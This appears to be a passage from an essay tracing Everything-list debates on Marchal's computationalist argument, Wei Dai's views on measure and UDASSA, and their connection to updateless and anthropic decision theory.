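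*The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* gives the full argument in eight steps. The argument doesn't require you to know the right level of description, which may include far more than your brain. Marchal allows that the whole Milky Way might have to be replaced.

The argument starts with teleportation. A machine in Brussels scans and destroys you, and another machine rebuilds you in Helsinki. By the first assumption, you survive. If the rebuilding is delayed by a year, an outside observer will record it, but the diary you carry will read the same as it would have without the delay.

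In the next step, you are duplicated into Sydney and Beijing, with a probability of 1/2 for each city. An outside observer can predict everything that will happen, but each copy's diary will name only one city, and you can't know beforehand which one yours will name. Delays don't change the probabilities, because no diary can record them. If the machine scans you in Brussels, leaves the original intact and rebuilds you in Amsterdam, you should still give Amsterdam a probability of 1/2, even if the copy won't exist for a long time. Marchal admits this is counterintuitive. The probabilities also stay the same if the copies wake up in sufficiently accurate computer simulations of the cities.

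The seventh step introduces the *universal dovetailer*, a program that runs all programs a little at a time, like the master program in Schmidhuber's model. It has to alternate between them because no method can exclude all the programs that never finish and keep all the others. To prove this, Marchal supposes there is a programming language that can express all the calculations that always finish, and no others. Its programs can be listed as P1, P2, P3 and so on. He defines g(*n*) as the output of the *n*th program when given the number *n*, plus 1. This calculation always finishes, so it must be on the list, at some position *k*. But then g(*k*) would have to equal g(*k*) + 1, which is impossible.

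Suppose that our universe is big enough and lasts long enough for a dovetailer to run in it forever. The dovetailer will pass through your present state infinitely often, in every environment that a program can generate. Since neither delays nor simulated surroundings make any difference, you could find yourself in any of the continuations. If you are about to drop a pen, how strongly you should expect it to fall depends on the measure of the continuations in which it does. The laws of physics are then averages over computations, and Marchal's rule for predicting what comes next is a form of RSSA.

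You could avoid this conclusion by supposing that the universe is too small to run a dovetailer. Marchal calls that supposition ad hoc, and the eighth step is meant to show that it doesn't help. This step relies on an argument that Marchal published in 1988 and the philosopher Tim Maudlin published independently in 1989. The argument concerns a computer that is having a dream, with no input or output. Because the course of the dream is fixed, you can modify the computer until it does almost nothing physically while the dream goes on. The modified computer gets the computation right only by accident and would fail if anything were different, so Maudlin adds spare parts that would take over in that case. Nothing is different, so the spare parts never move. The computer now passes the test that Carlton's idle stack failed, but it still does almost nothing. Marchal thinks it absurd that an experience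 could depend on so little physical activity, and concludes that the experience belongs to the computation itself, which exists in arithmetic.

You could do the same with the coins by fitting the idle stack with a mechanism that would rearrange the upper layers if anyone turned over a lower coin. But nobody ever turns one over, so the mechanism never moves, and it is hard to believe that attaching it makes two people start talking.

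The argument depends most on its eighth step. Without it, the argument shows only that physics would reduce to computation if a dovetailer were running somewhere, and we have no evidence of one. A materialist can reply that the spare parts matter even when they are idle, because what a machine would do in other circumstances is a physical fact about it. An airbag, for example, makes a car safer even on journeys without a crash. Kelly (2009), in *Consciousness is information?*, suggested instead that consciousness might lie in the pattern of full and empty water troughs that store the data in Maudlin's machine, in which case it doesn't matter how little the machine does. But Carlton's idle stack would then be conscious too, because it preserves every pattern that the coins went through.

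### Objections and replies

Leitl regarded numbers such as pi as products of the human brain. Marchal replied that this might be true locally, but that under comp the physical world, including brains, arises from mathematics. This reply works only for someone who already accepts arithmetical realism. If there was no arithmetic before there were brains, computations can't exist without computers. In May 2005, Finney suggested that a program might not need a machine to run it, and Brent Meeker raised a similar objection, asking in what sense the program exists if not as physical tokens.

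Philosophers have raised the same problem for the broader claim that the universe is a computation. In *Zuse's Thesis*, Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak argue that defenders of this claim need to explain what hardware could carry out the computation, show that all known physical phenomena could emerge from it, and find experimental evidence that it exists. Marchal rejects the demand for hardware, but still has to account for the known phenomena.

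King doubted that anyone could build the copying machine. By the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no device can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, so if minds depend on such states, nobody can duplicate you. Marchal thought that comp probably implies the theorem, because it is hard to see how anyone could copy matter if it is an average over infinitely many computations. He added that the copy has to be exact only if the machine works at exactly the right level of description, and that an approximate copy will do if it works at a finer level. The dovetailer also doesn't need a machine to scan and copy anyone, because it generates every state that a program can reach.

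King also cited the Kochen–Specker theorem, which shows that, except in the simplest quantum systems, you can't give every measurable quantity a definite value in advance that doesn't depend on what else you measure. He took this to mean that classical computations could never yield a quantum world. Marchal replied that King was confusing two levels. Classical logic holds for the arithmetic, but comp predicts that it fails for what observers inside it can verify. The theorem also doesn't prevent an ordinary computer from simulating a quantum system, since the computer can calculate the probabilities of the outcomes without giving every quantity a value in advance.

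In April, in a passage that Ruhl quoted, King asked how a classical computer could generate such a world for more than one observer. Marchal's conference paper gives a partial answer. If you duplicate a group of people together, those who arrive in the same city will agree about what happened and can settle their bets. But this does not show that most of the computations that could continue your experience contain other people.

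### Why does physics look computable?

On Marchal's view, what you see next depends on an average over infinitely many computations, and there may be no single program that computes that average. The world should therefore look uncomputable from the inside. Yet physicists can calculate what many systems will do, often very accurately. On 28 January Marchal conceded that this apparent computability "still remains the miracle".

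Finney could explain it by giving short programs most of the weight. Marchal's eight steps require a measure on computations but don't specify it, and in the second half of the conference paper he looks for clues in what a consistent machine can prove about itself. He counts a proposition as physically certain only if it is true in all of the machine's consistent continuations and at least one such continuation exists. The second condition is necessary because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent machine of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that it has any consistent continuation. Applying these conditions to the states that the dovetailer reaches leads to a kind of quantum logic, which Marchal described as weaker than the usual one.

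Marchal acknowledged that this is a small part of physics. On 19 January he wrote that nobody had yet shown that the world would appear stable under comp, and that comp would be false if the mathematics did not provide enough stability. Some people took his work as the start of a refutation of comp, and he allowed that they might be right.

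## Was Wei Dai posting less, and how do the 2004 posts relate to later decision theory?

Dai started only two threads on the Everything-list in 2004, compared with twelve in 1998. But the decline came well before 2004, and Dai had started no threads at all the year before. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* gives these totals:

| Year | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
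|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads Dai started | 12 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

More than half of these 37 threads date from the list's first two years.

Dai was also posting on other mailing lists. In February 2003 Dai replied on the Extropians list to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that our choices still matter if all possible universes exist. In 2004 Dai started three threads on the SL4 list: "escape from simulation", "dream qualia" and "SIAI's direction", the last about Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

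The timeline mostly leaves out replies. Dai wrote at least three on the Everything-list in 2004, two to Hawthorne in January and one to Finney in April, and they contain much of Dai's reasoning that year. The timeline therefore shows that Dai raised fewer new subjects after 1999, but not how much Dai wrote, which would require a count of all Dai's messages in each year. By May 2009 Dai was certainly following the list less closely, as Dai (2009) admitted in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, despite owning it.

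### Books for new members

In *recommended books*, Dai (2004) suggested three books on 24 January because many people had joined since the list last discussed them. Dai thought every member should read the first, a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. The second was Hartley Rogers's book on computability. The third, by the philosopher James Joyce, was on causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause. Dai listed questions that each book would help with. For Joyce's, these included whether probabilities still make sense if all possible universes exist, and how to make decisions in that case.

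Hawthorne asked why the choice of measure should be subjective. Dai replied the same day that the universal distribution has two problems: there is no objective way to choose the universal machine, and the distribution forces you to assume that uncomputable universes don't exist. You can avoid that assumption by basing the measure on a more powerful machine, such as one with a halting oracle, but then you have to decide how powerful to make it.

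Dai's third point would apply even if someone solved both problems. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that M is the objectively correct measure, but Bob makes his decisions using another measure, M'. He explains that he simply cares more about universe B than universe A. Dai could not think of anything Alice might say to convince Bob that he was being irrational.

Hawthorne had taken "complexity" to mean how long a program runs, but Dai explained the next day that it meant how much information the program contains. (A program that prints a trillion zeros takes a while to run but is very short.) Dai regretted that computer science degrees generally left this subject out and taught compilers and graphics instead.

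Dai's answer to Hawthorne fits awkwardly with the book list, which recommends Li and Vitányi's book partly because it helps explain why we don't see random deviations from the laws of physics. If a measure only records what you care about, it can't explain why no white rabbit has appeared so far, even if it can justify acting as if none will.

### "Conversation with a Bayesian"

On 19 April Dai posted an imaginary conversation with a Bayesian, someone who gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it by Bayes's rule as evidence comes in. The Bayesian agrees that many possible worlds contain someone with exactly your memories and experiences, and that each of these worlds has the structure of some class of sets. Observations can rule out some of these worlds, but more than one will always remain. The Bayesian would assign probabilities to the remaining worlds, but can't say where the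 initial probabilities, or priors, should come from.

Dai then asks about the hypothesis that the actual world is the class of all sets, which contains every mathematical structure. The Bayesian gives it a prior above zero and admits that a prior of 1 would never lead to different actions, so Dai asks why not just assume it is true. The Bayesian's principles of reasoning forbid this, but people justified those principles as simple and able to prevent absurd actions. Dai argues that the new assumption prevents absurd actions equally well and is simpler than a list of probabilities for possible worlds, and the Bayesian has no answer.

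Finney was confused by the claim about actions. He didn't see how someone certain of the hypothesis (a prior of 1) and someone who thought it very unlikely (a prior of one in a billion) could behave the same way. He thought this would require either that priors never affect what people do or that this hypothesis is special, and he found neither plausible.

Dai answered that it is the second. Once you are certain that everything exists, you can choose a new measure of how much you care about each part of the world that keeps your behaviour exactly the same.

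Suppose a bet gains you 3 in worlds with a total weight of 0.3 and loses you 1 in the others, which have a total weight of 0.7. (This example and the formula below are illustrations and do not come from the thread.) The bet is worth 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2, so you should take it. Its value is the same whether you think only one world exists or all of them do. If you think only one exists, the 0.3 is your probability that it is a winning one. If you think they all exist, the 0.3 is the share of your concern that goes to the winning worlds.

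The same method works for someone who is unsure whether everything exists. Let *q* be your probability that it does. If it does, you care about world *w* to the degree m(*w*). If only one world exists, the probability that it is *w* is p(*w*). An act with value u(*w*) in each world *w* is then worth

the sum, over all worlds *w*, of [(1 − *q*) × p(*w*) + *q* × m(*w*)] × u(*w*)

If you become certain that everything exists and use the part in square brackets as your new measure, every act keeps its old value, whether *q* was a half or one in a billion.

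This works only if the value of the whole is a weighted sum of the values of its parts. On another occasion Finney described a case, suggested by Dai, in which this condition fails. Suppose a coin toss will decide which fruit you get, and you slightly prefer apples to oranges. If there is only one world, you should ask for an apple whichever way the coin lands. But if both outcomes happen and you like variety, you might ask for an apple on heads and an orange on tails. With that preference, you would act differently after becoming certain that everything exists, and no new measure would prevent it.

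Finney followed the argument but saw two possible problems. Some Bayesians might think there are good philosophical reasons to prefer certain measures, in which case you can't adopt whichever one reproduces your old behaviour. He also saw no clear reason why observations should change your measure as Bayes's rule requires if you choose it freely.

Even if Dai is right that the two views lead to the same actions, the Bayesian can keep believing in a single actual world without acting any worse. The only reason to prefer Dai's assumption is that it is simpler.

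### Where the argument came from

In 1999 Dai had proposed a theory, which others later named UDASSA, that seems to need an objective measure. It uses the universal distribution to assign each observer-moment a measure, and applies the absolute self-sampling assumption. According to a summary posted to the Extropians list in June 1999, Yudkowsky argued that if nobody can define when a computation is taking place, there is no fact about whether it is. Since it is a fact that he has experiences, he concluded that they can't come from computation alone. Dai objected, apparently with UDASSA in mind, that a computational theory of consciousness doesn't need such a definition. Someone replied that Dai's approach was fascinating, but doubted that a theory of consciousness should depend on there being many universes.

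By 2001 Dai was inventing cases in which using absolute measure seems to lead to bad decisions. In one, two volunteers, Alice and Bob, temporarily lose their memories in identical virtual rooms. Pressing button 1 costs either of them $9. Pressing button 2 wins $10 for Alice but costs Bob $10. If each is equally likely to be Alice or Bob, they expect to break even on average with button 2, so both press it. Dai then supposed that Bob's mind runs on hardware that gives it a much higher measure. If it is 99 times Alice's (a figure chosen for illustration), each will be 99 per cent sure of being Bob, expect to lose $9.80 on average by pressing button 2, and press button 1 instead. Together they lose $18, whereas they would have lost nothing overall if both had pressed button 2.

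In *relevance of the real measure*, posted that December, Dai (2001) put forward the view behind the 2004 conversation. Suppose you can bet $10 at even odds that an experiment will have outcome "a", which it will in universe A (measure 0.9) but not in universe B (measure 0.1). Most people would take the bet. Dai pointed out that this assumes you care about universes in proportion to their measure, whereas you might care only about B. He proposed that all possible universes exist and that there is no objective measure on them. A measure is then just part of your utility function, the description of what you value.

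Finney objected that measure has to be connected with what you will experience. If A has nine times the measure, you will probably see "a", and you can't choose your reality. Someone in a single universe who bet only on unlikely outcomes would soon regret it. Dai replied that evolution would eliminate such people in a single universe, but in a multiverse they would prosper in the universes they cared about, just as Finney would in his. He added that people also care about things they will never see, which is why they write wills.

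Finney suggested that you might give one simulated world nine times the measure of another by running it nine times as often. Dai answered that the inhabitants wouldn't notice, and that it wasn't obvious why they should care nine times as much about the world that had run more often. George Levy added that the right decision can depend on whose existence you count. A person who cares only about their own continued experience might accept gambles that nobody with a family should take.

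Finney's objection is strongest as a defence of treating the theory of everything as science. If anyone may choose any measure, the theory doesn't predict what we will observe. Dai was willing to accept this, and wrote that without a decision theory a prediction is only a number attached to a statement.

In *decision theory papers*, Dai (2002) asked who else was interested in decision theory for a world containing all universes. The papers Dai recommended included one by the economist Barton Lipman about agents who don't know all the logical consequences of what they know. Dai's other threads that year included "self-sampling assumption is incorrect" in June and "a framework for multiverse decision theory" in August.

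### Finney adopts the theory that Dai gave up

In July 2005 Finney adopted UDASSA under the name "UD + ASSA". He saw the universal distribution as an account of what exists, and the self-sampling assumption as a looser account of how we relate to it. Five days later he listed eight predictions of the theory. For example, there should not be vastly more aliens than humans, or vastly more people in the future than are alive today, and you should hardly ever find yourself a million-year-old caveman.

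Finney also listed the theory's problems, including one that Dai had first pointed out. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, then after *n* two-way splits there are 2^*n* branches, so it takes *n* bits to say which one contains you, and your weight falls to almost nothing. A universe with a single random history has the same problem, because its program has to contain the *n* random bits. Finney preferred to solve this by supposing that quantum events only look random and actually come from a short program, like the "random" numbers in a computer game. He found it ironic that a theory of all universes would then imply that many-worlds is false.

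Dai (2005) attacked the theory in *is induction unformalizable?*, three days after Finney's first message. In his thought experiment, aliens offer to sell Earth black boxes that they say are halting oracles, and a free sample passes every test. But an AI programmed with UD+ASSA decides what Earth buys. It gives halting oracles a probability of zero, so it concludes that the box has been right by chance. Dai thought no sensible person would keep believing this whatever the evidence.

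The AI researcher Ben Goertzel passed on to the list a suggestion from Moshe Looks that the box might work only for programs up to a certain size. Dai replied that the AI would still be too sceptical. Solving the halting problem for all programs of up to *S* bits requires about *S* bits of information that no shorter program can produce, so the AI gives the box a probability of about 2^-*S* of being able to do it. Even if the box had already been shown to work for programs of up to *S* bits, the AI would give it only a 2^-100 chance of working for programs 100 bits longer.

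This was the second problem Dai had described to Hawthorne in January 2004. Dai had earlier proposed to solve it with a measure based on descriptions in the language of set theory, which can describe uncomputable objects. But that measure still gives zero to a device that can decide every statement of set theory. Goertzel replied that no finite mind can tell an uncomputable process from one that is merely too hard for it to compute. Finney at first held that the aliens must be cheating, but the next day included Dai's argument among the challenges to UD+ASSA. The argument is still in use, and *Probabilities are not the right concept* cites it as a reason not to assume that the universe is computable.

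Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, then explained what was wrong with the other half of the theory. In his thought experiment, a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 extra copies of you. You and any copies must then say whether it landed on 0, and you will all give the same answer. If you are right, the scientist will support your family, who are outside the computer.

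If the die lands on 0, which has a one in ten chance, there are 91 copies of you; otherwise there is only one. Under ASSA, your probability that it landed on 0 is therefore 9.1 / (9.1 + 0.9), or 91 per cent. Yet you should say that it didn't, because that answer supports your family in nine universes out of ten, and the number of copies makes no difference to them. Dai suggested that ASSA seems right only because nobody has been able to copy minds, so the measure of your experiences has always been proportional to the measure of the outcomes you affect.

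Stathis Papaioannou replied that the answer would change if you wanted a reward for yourself. If each correct copy gets $1, answering "0" is worth $9.10 on average across all the copies, and the other answer is worth only 90 cents. Finney found it compelling that you were probably in the larger group, at least once the copies had begun to differ, but agreed that you should ignore this when you answer. Dai asked why, in that case, you should bother with the probability. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) called UD+ASSA a flawed but useful step towards a more general kind of rationality.

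### Updateless and anthropic decision theory

In August 2009 Dai introduced what became *updateless decision theory*, or UDT, on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Under UDT, you choose a rule for responding to what you might observe, and you judge the rule by its effects in all possible worlds, weighted as they were before you observed anything. In the first version you chose the response to each observation separately, but in February 2010 Dai changed the theory so that you choose all the responses together.

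Finney's second question of April 2004 was how observations should change a freely chosen measure. Under UDT, they don't have to. Suppose a light is red in worlds with a total weight of 0.4. A bet gains you 3 in red-light worlds with a weight of 0.3 and loses you 1 in the other 0.1. What you do on seeing red makes no difference where the light is green, so you can ignore those worlds. The bet is worth 0.3 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. If you first used Bayes's rule to turn the weights into probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the bet would be worth 2, but you would take it in both cases. In November 2009 Dai made the same point about a theory by Paolo Ghirardato, whose agents can use either the weights or the probabilities and act identically.

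The two methods differ when your response to one observation affects worlds in which you observe something else. In *counterfactual mugging*, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. If you update on seeing tails, you have nothing to gain by paying. But the rule "pay on tails" has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), so under UDT you pay.

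Dai documented some of the links between this theory and the Everything-list. In June 2012 Dai published a list of problems that had motivated UDT. They included how to make decisions if all possible worlds exist (a question from the 2004 book list) and how to avoid assuming that the universe is computable. Dai also continued to defend the 2001 view of measure after inventing UDT. *Shock Level 5* quotes a December 2009 post in which Dai suggested that every possible world exists and that a world's probability is just how much one cares about it.

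This shows that the questions Dai was asking in 2004 helped to produce UDT, but not that the 2004 threads did, because he had already asked most of those questions by 2002. The April conversation also lacks UDT's main innovation. It is about what the weights mean, and no one in it suggests choosing a rule in advance or keeping the original weights. Finney's question about updating points towards that idea, but there is no evidence that it led Dai to it.

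Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) is less closely connected to the list. Armstrong described it as a version of UDT for problems about one's place among observers, so it clearly draws on Dai's work, but any influence from the 2004 threads is indirect. Under this theory, you use the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds and choose as if you controlled the decisions of everyone whose choice is linked to yours. How much you should pay for a bet then depends on whose gains you care about.

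The theory applies to the puzzle Papaioannou gave in October 2004, in which a coin toss sends you into a dark room with either 1,000 people or 10. Suppose everyone in your room can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the room is the one with 1,000 people, and that everyone reasons as you do. You should pay up to 1000/1010 of a dollar, or 99 cents, if you care about the group's total winnings, but no more than 50 cents if you care about the average per person. These prices match the two probabilities the puzzle contrasted, 99 per cent and one half.
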